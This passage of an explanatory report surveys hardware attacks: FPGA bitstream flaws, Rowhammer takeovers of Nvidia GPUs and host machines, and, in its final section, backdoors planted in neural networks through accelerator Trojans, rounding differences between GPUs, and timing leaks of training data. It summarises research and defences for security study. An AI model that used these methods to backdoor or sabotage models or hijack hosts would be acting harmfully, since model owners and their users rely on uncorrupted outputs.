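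Earlier attacks on these chips needed laboratory equipment. Since 2011, researchers had recovered Xilinx keys by measuring the chip's power consumption, which takes an oscilloscope and some expertise. Starbleed needs only the encrypted file and a connection to the chip's configuration port, which many boards expose for debugging. The researchers argue that an attacker might do all this remotely if a networked microcontroller operates that port. Xilinx disputed the severity, telling SecurityWeek that the only proven method needs close physical access and that an adversary with such access raises many other concerns. The paper presents the remote attack as a possibility, so its claim can be consistent with Xilinx's.

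Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after the researchers reported it in September 2019, and agreed that it could not be patched without changing the silicon. Its newer UltraScale chips resisted the attack. For 7-series chips already in use, the researchers could suggest only measures that make an attack harder, such as obscuring the design or wiring the board so that an attack triggers a reset and erases the key.

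### JustSTART

UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips can check an RSA signature on the bitstream. The owner signs the bitstream with a private key, and the chip holds a fingerprint of the matching public key in its fuses. The chip has to hold the whole bitstream to check the signature before using it. A separate buffer would take too much space, so the chip writes the design into the programmable logic and checks it there.

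The command that starts the signature check comes at the end of the configuration file, outside the part that the signature covers. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found in *JustSTART* that replacing this command with ordinary start-up commands makes the chip run the unchecked design already in its logic, even when the owner has blown the fuse meant to make signatures compulsory.

The team found the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a device many deliberately malformed inputs and watching for odd behaviour. In one run they tried 32,768 files in 17 hours, and two of the files started the chip despite an invalid signature. With the same tool, they also rediscovered Starbleed on the 7-series and found three more registers through which that attack works.

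An attacker who can replace the stored bitstream or reach a configuration port can run any unencrypted design on the chip. The team tried to extend the attack to reveal encrypted designs but failed. AMD cannot remove the flaw because it is in the silicon, but owners can block the attack. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) tells them to blow a different fuse, which forces encryption. This works because the missing command also starts decryption, so without it an encrypted design stays scrambled and useless.

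According to the JustSTART paper, US Defense Department guidance from 2022 recommended only authentication, not encryption, to protect against an adversary who swaps the bitstream. To fix the vulnerability, owners who followed that advice on these chips have to set a fuse on every unit, including those already in the field.

### Reading the configuration with light

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and makers usually mount high-performance chips face down, with the bare back of the silicon on top. Someone who removes the lid can shine a focused beam through the back and measure the reflection, which varies with the state of each transistor. Failure-analysis laboratories use this technique to debug chips. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) used it to attack FPGA bitstream encryption. On a 7-series chip, they found the wires that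 carry the bitstream just after decryption and read the data from them.

Two results from 2026 use the same technique on other targets. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) exploits a check for configuration errors in 7-series chips. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration, so these chips can periodically reread their configuration, in decrypted form, and compare it with a checksum. By probing the circuitry that does this, the researchers reconstructed the complete netlist of an encrypted design, though not the data that changes while the design runs. Safety rules often require such a check, so some owners could not switch it off to block the attack.

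AMD's bulletin *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (10 February 2026) describes an attack on the same feature of the same chips. In it, AMD thanks seven researchers, none of whom wrote *Leakback CRC*, so two teams may have found the leak independently.

The later result concerns partial reconfiguration, in which an FPGA replaces part of its circuit while the rest keeps running. Some designs decrypt the new part in the programmable logic and pass it to the chip's internal configuration port. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) reports that a researcher read the decrypted data as it crossed that port on an Artix-7 chip. AMD believes that other 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices are exposed in principle. The Starbleed researchers had discussed, as one remedy, a replaceable decryption engine built in the programmable logic, which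 others had already demonstrated on a Zynq-7000. Such an engine can be updated to fix bugs, but if it loads designs through the internal port, an attacker with a probe can read them there.

Both attacks need physical possession of the chip, unrestricted access to the back of the die and specialised equipment. AMD has offered no patch for either. It advises customers to keep their systems physically secure and, where the risk is higher, to use tamper-resistant enclosures or to embed the chip in resin.

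Opening the package can also expose data without the use of light. Some large FPGAs consist of several dies side by side, and AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* acknowledges that someone who opens the package can read the unencrypted configuration from the links between the dies. AMD believes a mitigation it supplies prevents this.

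Another physical attack targets the data in a running design. Careful designers keep keys on the chip only briefly and add alarms that respond to tampering. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* explains that a sudden drop in the supply voltage defeats both protections, because the transistors can no longer switch but the memory keeps its contents, which gives an attacker time to read them. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2025), researchers used the attack on FPGAs running OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, and got past its alarm system. They also proposed and tested a countermeasure meant for FPGAs already in use.

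### AMD's threat model and the Versal TR parts

AMD says that optical probing is outside the threat model for 7-series FPGAs, meaning that AMD never promised that the bitstream protection would withstand such an attack. This is reasonable for a chip in a locked data centre, but less so for one in a missile or field radio that an opponent might capture, and customers buy FPGAs for such uses. Every unit of a product normally runs the same design, so a netlist recovered from a single captured or purchased device exposes the design of every unit, along with any secret that the designers wrote into the gateware.

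On 12 November 2026 AMD announced the Versal TR ("tamper-resistant") devices, designed to protect security-critical systems from physical attacks. According to AMD's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, each device has a second die bonded across the entire back of the main one. Sensors in the second die detect physical attacks, and the device will not start if someone has removed that die or tampered with it. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

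The idea predates AMD's product. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* cites a shield for the back of secure chips that the French research institute CEA-Leti presented in 2017, and researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute who in 2024 called such defences highly effective but expensive. AMD's contribution would be to sell such a defence as a standard part. TechRadar also found a footnote in which AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. The product page has no public link to the documents that specify those methods.

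Outsiders cannot test the shield until samples exist. It also does not protect the 7-series chips in existing equipment, whose owners still have to rely on enclosures and locked doors.

### Altering a finished design

An attacker who gets past encryption and authentication must still make a useful change to a file of tens of millions of bits, in a format the manufacturer does not fully publish. In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how hard this is. They targeted OpenTitan on a 7-series FPGA and assumed the attacker could read the bitstream and load a modified one, which Starbleed makes realistic for that family.

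The method first translates enough of the bitstream back into a netlist to find the signals of interest and the unused parts of the chip. The attacker then designs a small circuit that reads or overrides those signals. Software places this circuit in unused logic, routes it through unused wires, and merges it into the original file by changing only the bits it affects. The original design keeps working alongside the added circuit, and the attacker doesn't need to understand the whole design.

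The team tried four additions, with these results:

| Addition to OpenTitan | Extra lookup tables | Time for automated steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recorder that copied the encryption key out through the debugging port | 34 | 108 seconds |
| A Trojan in the encryption circuit that replaced one block of output with the key, encrypted so that only the attacker could read it | 257 | 265 seconds |
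| A Trojan in the processor that swapped the program's encryption key for the attacker's | 36 | 83 seconds |
| A Trojan in the processor that ran extra instructions and sent the key out as an additional message | 412 | 502 seconds |

The largest addition increased OpenTitan's 51,756 lookup tables by only 0.8 percent and changed about 4 kilobytes of a 9.3-megabyte file.

The times exclude the work of designing each addition. The researchers also used OpenTitan's published source code to locate their signals. An attacker with only the bitstream would need to find the signals by reverse engineering, which the researchers describe as tedious and error-prone for complex designs. However, other researchers have already located the encryption registers in OpenTitan that way.

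Some of the changes would leave traces. Replacing a block of output makes that block unreadable to the legitimate recipient, who might blame a transmission error, and an additional message could look like meaningless data on the line. Swapping the key is harder to notice when the same device encrypts the data and later decrypts it, as in cloud storage, because the data still decrypts correctly.

The paper considers several defences and finds none sufficient alone. Filling the unused logic with dummy circuits leaves an attacker less room, but designers have no efficient way to do this without disturbing the real design. Self-tests may not detect a change made inside the circuit, and an attacker can disable them. The paper recommends using an FPGA as a trust anchor, the component on which a system's other security checks depend, only when its owner can reliably rule out bitstream manipulation.

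### The Cisco Trust Anchor

Cisco had already sold a product that fell short of this standard. Many of its business routers, switches and firewalls contain an FPGA-based Trust Anchor module that helps check at start-up that the device is running genuine Cisco software. In 2019, *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, showed that changing the FPGA's bitstream could defeat the module. The attack altered only the settings of the FPGA's input and output pins, which are much simpler to decode than its logic, and so avoided most of the reverse engineering.

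The attacker needs administrator-level access to the device's operating system. With it, according to Cisco (2019), they could write a modified image to the FPGA and either make the device unusable or tamper with the start-up check, which might let malicious software load. *Thrangrycat* (2019), an advisory from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, CERT-EU, adds that an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw remotely by combining it with another in Cisco's web interface. Restricting physical access to the hardware, as Xilinx advised after Starbleed, therefore does not protect against this attack.

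Cisco promised software updates and said there were no workarounds. Ang Cui, one of the researchers who found the flaw, said in a statement quoted by SC Media that a firmware patch would reduce the risk but that a complete repair meant replacing the chip. An update can make it harder for an intruder to write to the FPGA's memory. But if an intruder has already done so, the component that should have revealed the change is itself compromised, so owners who update later cannot rely on it to show that the device is clean.

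### Trojans that the owner signs

A Trojan from a licensed block or the design software is already in the bitstream when the owner encrypts and signs it, so the chip will accept the bitstream as genuine.

A supplier can make such a Trojan particularly hard to find by leaving it out of the block and adding it once the chip is running. Puschner and colleagues describe work by Nils Albartus and others, also from 2024, on harmless-looking designs that write the Trojan into the logic through the FPGA's internal configuration port. The signed file that a reviewer examines therefore doesn't contain the Trojan. Ender, Hahn and colleagues found that chip makers treat this port as trusted and give it few of the protections of the external ones, which makes it a weak point. A reviewer can at least ask why a licensed block needs the port, though some blocks legitimately need it for partial reconfiguration.

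Reviewing source code gives less protection against a compromised design suite, because clean source can still produce a malicious bitstream. The owner would need to translate the finished bitstream back into a netlist and compare it with the intended design, and FPGA makers' secrecy about the format makes this harder. Independent researchers have documented most of the 7-series format in an open database called Project X-Ray. Ender, Moradi and Paar note that such documentation could help people find Trojans and formally verify the output of vendors' tools. This documentation was also the basis for the alterations to OpenTitan. Secrecy seems a poor defence, because a determined attacker can reconstruct the format while an ordinary customer cannot.

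### Sharing an FPGA in the cloud

Cloud companies rent out FPGAs to customers who load their own gateware. Authenticating the bitstream does little to protect the companies from these customers, who are entitled to load designs. A hostile customer could submit a design that overheats or short-circuits the chip, so companies have to inspect designs before loading them.

Partial reconfiguration would also let several customers use different regions of one chip at the same time, sharing its power supply, its external memory and the mechanism that loads new designs. Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud* summarises research by Bharadwaj Madabhushi, who studied shared cloud FPGAs at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and now works at AMD. He found ways to bypass access controls at the bitstream level, and that data could remain in memory where someone else might recover it. Giving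 each customer a whole FPGA prevents simultaneous sharing of the chip, but the next customer could still find leftover data unless the cloud provider clears the memory first.

*Hacking the Fabric* (2024) examines faults that corrupt a partial bitstream on its way into the chip. With the checksum on, as it is by default, the loading system detected the damage and refused the file. With the checksum off, the corrupted design loaded, and a test circuit that should have blinked its lights regularly blinked them irregularly. The paper notes that the checksum is off when the partial bitstream is encrypted. A customer who encrypts a design to hide it from other users of the chip therefore needs another way to check that it arrived intact.

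## Weaknesses in accelerator firmware, drivers and memory

A GPU relies on firmware, drivers and memory that its buyer can hardly inspect, though it has no gateware for an attacker to replace. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that a program with no special rights could take over an Nvidia graphics card by disturbing its memory, and then take over the host computer.

### The privileged parts around a GPU

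*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia divides control of a card. Programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have the fewest privileges. They reach the card only through Nvidia's libraries and its kernel driver, which runs on the host computer's main processor with the operating system's full privileges. The driver allocates the card's memory and builds the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. Each program has its own page tables, which keep it out of other programs' data.

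The GPU System Processor (GSP) and the memory management unit also have high privilege. The GSP is a small control processor that runs Nvidia's firmware, starts up the card and manages its resources. The memory management unit looks up the page tables when a program reads or writes. Both can write messages directly into the host's memory for the driver to read. The memory controllers, which pass requests to the memory chips, play no part in deciding who may read what.

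Cloud companies often run each customer's program in a container, which has its own files but shares the operating system's kernel with the other containers on the machine. GPU container software has to give the program access to the GPU, and parts of it run with administrator rights to do so. All the containers also depend on the same GPU driver, so a flaw in the driver can let a program escape its container even if the container software has no flaws.

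Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Administrators use it to monitor, restart or reinstall a server remotely, even when the main processor is off. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the BMC can also reach the GPU without going through the main processor, which lets administrators check the card's error-correction setting.

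In attestation, a device signs a statement of the code it is running. This can reveal altered firmware but not flaws in the genuine firmware, because a genuine copy passes the check.

### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading from a row activates the whole row, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak a little faster. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the flipped bit, which may belong to another user or to the driver.

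The number of activations needed has generally fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. They measured a typical figure of about 11,000 on GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory.

Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit inside the memory chip that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate many decoy rows.

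Rowhammer attacks had worked against CPUs for a decade before anyone made one work on a discrete GPU. Two things made the attack harder: Nvidia does not publish which memory addresses share a row, and reading GPU memory takes about four times as long as reading CPU memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) worked out the layout from small timing differences and ran many threads at once to make up for the slow memory. Together the threads reached almost 500,000 activations per refresh period, five times the rate of a single thread.

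### GPUHammer and model weights

The researchers attacked an RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks, or sections, they targeted.

A single bit flip can still badly degrade an AI model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. The researchers used single flips of this kind to cause accuracy losses of 56 to 80 percent in five image-recognition models.

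The attacker has to share the card with the victim and get the victim's weights placed on one of the few weak cells. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped one, also has to be off. Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

### GPUBreach and control of the host

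GPUBreach, from the same University of Toronto group, attacks page tables instead of a model's weights. Nvidia cards keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. Each entry contains a physical address, so flipping one bit of that address makes the entry point to a different location. If that location holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can rewrite that table to read or change anything in the card's memory. The driver normally keeps page tables away from user data, but the researchers found a way to make it put the two side by side.

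They again used an RTX A6000 with ECC off. Searching six banks took about 21 hours and produced 34 flips, nine of them in useful positions. Once they had a suitable flip, gaining control of the card's memory took less than 20 seconds. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* gives 20 seconds for the entire compromise, but that figure leaves out the search.

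The team used this control in several ways:

- It stole a private encryption key from another program in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.
- It copied the weights of a large language model from a running server.
- It disabled one instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does much of the arithmetic for AI models. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing among a thousand categories. Running time changed by less than 7 percent.

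The change to cuBLAS, which Lin and colleagues call stealthy, is hidden in the sense that users cannot see the code on the card and a check of the model's weights would find nothing wrong. But anyone who looked at the answers would notice such a large loss of accuracy. To stay hidden, a saboteur would have to do subtler damage, which the experiment did not attempt.

The attack then moves from the card to the host. A graphics card can read and write the host's memory directly, so computers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) that confines each device to the areas assigned to it. With the IOMMU on, a hijacked GPU can reach only the buffers it shares with its driver. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from these buffers without checking them. One of these values was the length of a message from the GSP. By falsifying it, they made the driver write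 past the end of its own buffer and, after further steps, obtained a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

This part of the attack also assumes that the attacker can learn certain kernel addresses by other means, and the GPU needs a reset afterward. A downloaded program running on someone's own workstation could carry it out, without a second user on the machine.

### The choice to leave error correction off

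Every GPUBreach result depends on ECC being off, which is a common setting. On cards with GDDR memory, ECC uses 6.25 percent of memory capacity, or three of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and slows work by up to 10 percent. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

GPUBreach was reported to Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. Google paid a $600 bounty.

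Two other teams reached the host in 2026 by related routes. Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory in about a minute. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge, which does much the same and caused 1,171 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060. Both attacks work only when the IOMMU is off, and Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, often leaves it off by default.

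### GPUThor and cards with error correction on

ECC on these cards appears to protect each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three can look like one, and the hardware's repair then leaves the data wrong. The early attacks caused so few flips that two hardly ever fell within the same 16 bytes, so ECC stopped them.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cause far more bit flips. Earlier GPU attacks activated the important rows and the decoys about equally often. The Toronto group found that the A6000's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and used this to spend more of the time on the important rows. The figures below are from their comparison, with ECC off.

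| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Works with ECC on | Reaches the host with the IOMMU on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged model weights | No | Does not reach it |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |

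An RTX A5000 was worse still, at about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The best-known attack on ordinary DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000.

With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors in four of the A6000's memory banks, or about one an hour. The hardware could detect these errors but not repair them, and each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers estimate that a card under continuous attack in a cloud data centre would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

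These errors can also lead to a takeover, because programs on the card keep running for about ten milliseconds after the hardware detects one. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this. Ten milliseconds is long enough to seize the host if the IOMMU is off, but too short for the GPUBreach method of bypassing an active IOMMU. For that, the attackers needed a triple bit flip that ECC repaired wrongly without stopping any programs.

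They found one such error in four banks, which make up only about 1 percent of the card's memory. If the rest is similar, the whole card would contain about a hundred, though one example is a poor basis for an estimate. The preparation took four days and the attack itself less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover worked with ECC on for all four cards the group tested, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC on only for the A6000. The other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on, so those customers could not follow Nvidia's advice.

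Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises it for the institutions that supply its machines. Nvidia recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how users share GPUs. It says a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, and that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Substantially limit" is the safer reading, because GPUBreach and the triple-flip version of GPUThor both reached the host with the IOMMU enabled.

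Monitoring should catch a careless attacker. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and when ECC repairs a triple bit flip incorrectly, the count includes it as an ordinary corrected error. Lin and colleagues think a complete defence needs stronger error correction or better protection inside the memory chips, which owners cannot add to cards they already have.

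### Cards that have not shown bit flips

The confirmed cases are all Nvidia cards from the 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, so the problem is not confined to a few bad units. They found none on eight cards of the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada.

The GPUThor patterns produced no flips on these GPUs:

- **GDDR6:** the mobile RTX 3080, the A10, the L4, the L40 and the workstation cards of the Ada generation
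- **GDDR6X:** the RTX 4090
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM):** the A30

The GPUHammer website also reports no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM. None of the teams reports a flip on a GPU with HBM, the memory used in the accelerators that train the largest AI models.

These tests are not strong evidence of immunity. For each card on its list, the GPUThor team tested one gigabyte of memory with patterns developed for a different model. The A6000 looked fairly resistant in 2025, with eight flips, but a year later the same group was getting thousands in every bank. Lin and colleagues also cite tests in which researchers attached HBM2 chips to an FPGA and produced flips after about 20,000 activations. The memory can therefore fail, but it is unknown whether a program running on the GPU can make it fail. In a 2025 notice, Nvidia suggested that several generations might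 be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, its more recent data-centre designs. Chips of those two generations that have error correction inside the memory turn it on automatically.

### Flaws in the driver and in server-management firmware

The unchecked values that GPUBreach exploited are flaws in the driver, separate from the weakness in the memory. They lead to full control of the host and affect many machines. The researchers confirmed that the method works on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, whatever the GPU model. They also tested it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, using simulated bit flips because they could not cause real ones. The exposure is limited because an attacker must already control the GPU to use the flaws.

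Nvidia could fix these flaws in software by having the driver check every value it receives from the card. The researchers recommend this, but in its reply to them Nvidia mentioned only a possible change to its security notice. Until the driver makes those checks, an attacker who finds another way to hijack the GPU could reach the host by the same route.

The BMC has a worse record. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, allowed anyone who could reach the management interface to skip the login and control the server. It received a severity score of 10 out of 10. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used.

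AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each server remained vulnerable until its manufacturer built the fix into a firmware update and its owner installed it. A buyer who had carefully chosen a GPU maker and a server brand might not have known that AMI's code was in the machine.

### Accident or design

Nothing suggests that anyone planted these flaws. Rowhammer affects several types of memory because manufacturers pack the cells so closely. The driver leaves values unchecked in dozens of places, apparently because its developers assumed that messages from the card were genuine. A planted flaw would more likely be a single missing check in otherwise careful code.

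But a single missing check is also one of the most common programming mistakes, so a planted one could easily pass for an accident. Similarly, the memory's built-in defence acts once in 72 refresh intervals, and its makers keep the design secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were saving power, misjudged the threat or wanted a weak spot. The only evidence of their intent would be inside the company, in design documents and records of who changed what.

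GPUBreach used Rowhammer to gain control of the GPU, but someone who had altered the GSP's firmware or put a Trojan in the chip could send the driver the same false values without flipping any bits. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier project, Thunderclap, in which researchers built a hostile device from an FPGA, plugged it into a computer and took control with the IOMMU on. An owner who distrusts a GPU therefore cannot contain it with the IOMMU alone, because the driver, which comes from the company that made the card, also has to treat the card as a possible attacker. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver, and the Toronto researchers found the unchecked values by reading it. Nvidia has not published the source of the GSP's firmware, where the same kind of search would be much harder.

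## Hardware that can alter or expose an AI model

Unlike the cuBLAS sabotage, a well-hidden attack would leave the model working and change its answers only on chosen inputs. Machine-learning researchers also call this a backdoor, and they call the input pattern that activates it, such as a small coloured square in a photograph, the trigger. An attacker usually plants the backdoor by altering the model's parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, so the usual defences inspect the model and assume the chip can be trusted.

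### A Trojan that swaps parameters inside the accelerator

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, hid a Trojan in a commercial accelerator design that Xilinx supplies for its FPGAs. The accelerator ran a network that recognises German traffic signs. The Trojan was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever the image contained a trigger patch covering 6.25 percent of it.

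The accelerator cannot hold a whole model, so it fetches the parameters piece by piece from the system's main memory. The Trojan checks the address of each fetch against a list and, when one matches, replaces some of the arriving parameters with the attacker's before the arithmetic begins. The copy in main memory never changes, so its cryptographic fingerprint still matches the original, and software that scans models for backdoors detects none.

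A chip's designer rarely knows which models customers will run. The attacker therefore has to regain access to the chip once it is in service, extract the model, work out the replacements and load them into the Trojan, for instance while the car containing the chip is in a workshop. In the experiment, the researchers loaded the replacements with a bitstream update. Anyone who can do that to an FPGA could insert the whole Trojan at the same time, so the two-stage attack matters mainly for fixed-function chips, on which they did not test it.

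The Trojan has little storage, so the backdoor must change very few parameters. Accelerators make this harder because they usually run a quantised model, with each parameter rounded to one of 256 levels spread between the smallest and largest values. One method needed only two changes before rounding, but these were so large that they widened the range, and rounding then altered almost all of the final layer's parameters. The team therefore made more changes and kept each one small.

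The accelerator misread 78 percent of the stop signs that carried the trigger when 30 parameters were replaced. The rate levelled off at about 83 percent with 40 or more replacements. Warnecke and colleagues say that 30 parameters make up 0.069 percent of the model, but that percentage is correct only for the final layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. Quantisation alone lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 97.4 to 94.5 percent, and the backdoored versions stayed at around 94 percent. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down.

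### Half in the chip and half in the model

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) needs a much simpler circuit because most of the attack is built into the model. The attack alters the weights of one to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the trigger, a three-by-three-pixel square. The model's answer barely depends on these neurons, so the model still classifies the image correctly on a chip without the circuit.

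On the malicious chip, one small circuit reads the sign bit of the marked neuron's output, or the eight bits that record the output's size. If the value is high enough, another circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

The team tested the attack on four image datasets. Without the Trojan, the altered models put at most 0.6 percent of triggered images in the attacker's class. With it, the one-neuron version of the attack always succeeded, and the three-neuron version succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

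Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for a small pattern able to push images into one class, found none, because no pattern has that effect on the model alone. Retraining did not help, even when the defender had examples of the trigger. The model already gives images containing the trigger the right label, so training has nothing to correct and leaves the signal in place.

The evidence about the complete system is weaker. Two detectors that look only at inputs and outputs did little better than chance when the Trojan was active, but they did about as badly on the conventional backdoor the team used for comparison.

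The added circuits take up 71 to 100 square micrometres, at most 0.1 percent of the area of the accelerators in the study. They raise power use by up to 3.4 percent in the smallest design and by no more than 0.05 percent in the other two. These figures are estimates from chip-design software. Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware detection tests. They call the Trojan undetectable on the argument that normal manufacturing variation hides such small differences.

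HAMLOCK targets custom chips for phones, cars and other devices, where the customer gives its model to an outside company to install. The study did not cover commercial GPUs. On an accelerator that runs many different models, the attacker must also control the compiler, so that it sends the marked neurons to the altered circuits. A chip vendor controls the compiler, but a lone engineer at a foundry normally does not.

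An attacker can also activate a backdoor in a neural network by deliberately causing a physical fault in the hardware that runs it. Hommes and colleagues (2026) do this on small embedded devices in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*.

### A model whose answer depends on the GPU

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits slight differences in how different GPUs round the same sum, so it needs no malicious hardware.

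Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four 0.4s. If it starts with 100, each step gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and 101.6 rounds to 102. If the total is the score for "stop sign" and a rival class has scored 101, the order of addition determines which class wins.

Real GPUs keep far more digits, but they also group additions differently. For a 10,000-term sum whose exact value is 1, an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

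Such differences rarely change a prediction, so the attacker picks a target image and adjusts the model's parameters until the image's two leading classes almost tie. The attacker then tries small changes, either reordering parameters in a way that would not matter in exact arithmetic or flipping five bits, until two GPUs classify the image differently. A customer might test such a model on a cheap GPU and deploy it on a faster one. If the deployed system misclassified the target image, an investigator who ran the same image on the test machine would get the correct answer.

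The team tested three image-recognition networks on five Nvidia set-ups, one of them an A100 with part of its capacity partitioned off. For almost every pair of set-ups, the attack succeeded at least 94 percent of the time, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. It failed for one network between the whole and the partitioned A100, which gave identical results. Making a network give a different result on one GPU type than on all the others mostly worked more than 90 percent of the time, but success rates fell as low as 64 percent for one network.

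The attacker has to choose the target images in advance. The success rate stayed above 50 percent for up to four images in one model, and the attack stopped being effective beyond that. It also fails if the image changes by more than about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent. Changing one pixel by a single brightness level in an ordinary image file amounts to tens of thousands of those steps. The attack therefore suits a system that receives exact files, such as an upload filter, better than one that takes images from a camera.

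Möller and colleagues tried four defences:

- **Adding noise to the input** worked once the noise exceeded that threshold.
- **Processing several images together** changes the order of the arithmetic, but it stopped some backdoors and left others fully working.
- **Using lower precision** left between 10 and 25 percent of the backdoors working.
- **Retraining briefly on clean images** removed at least 94 percent of the backdoors in one step and more than 99 percent in three.

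They recommend retraining, which works here because the backdoor depends on a near-tie that almost any adjustment upsets.

### Power saving that reveals training data

An accelerator can also expose information about a model even when nobody has tampered with either. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) studied AMX, a matrix arithmetic unit that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors. To save energy, the processor powers down an idle AMX unit in stages. A matrix instruction takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has been idle for a long time.

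An attacker who can run a program on the same core as the victim's model can time one of their own AMX instructions. If it runs quickly, the model has used AMX recently. The attacker does not need to see the model's answers.

Some networks stop calculating early when they are confident, and networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. How much a model uses AMX can therefore indicate whether it trained on a given example. The researchers tested this on a 24-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, that could stop after layer 12. This method identified 78 percent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others, an overall accuracy of 81 percent.

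That is good enough to be worrying if the attacker already strongly suspects that, for example, a particular copyrighted text was in the training data, but it is poor for searching a large collection. If one candidate in a hundred came from the training data, fewer than 5 percent of the attacker's positive results would be correct.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to only some of its sub-networks, and the timing also revealed which part of the model had handled an input. The attack was always right when the two sub-networks differed by at least eight layers, but its accuracy fell to 82 percent at a difference of four layers and 46 percent at two, which is no better than guessing. Models with sub-networks of equal size should therefore leak much less this way. The timing differences also appeared inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which uses hardware isolation meant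 to protect code even from the machine's operator.

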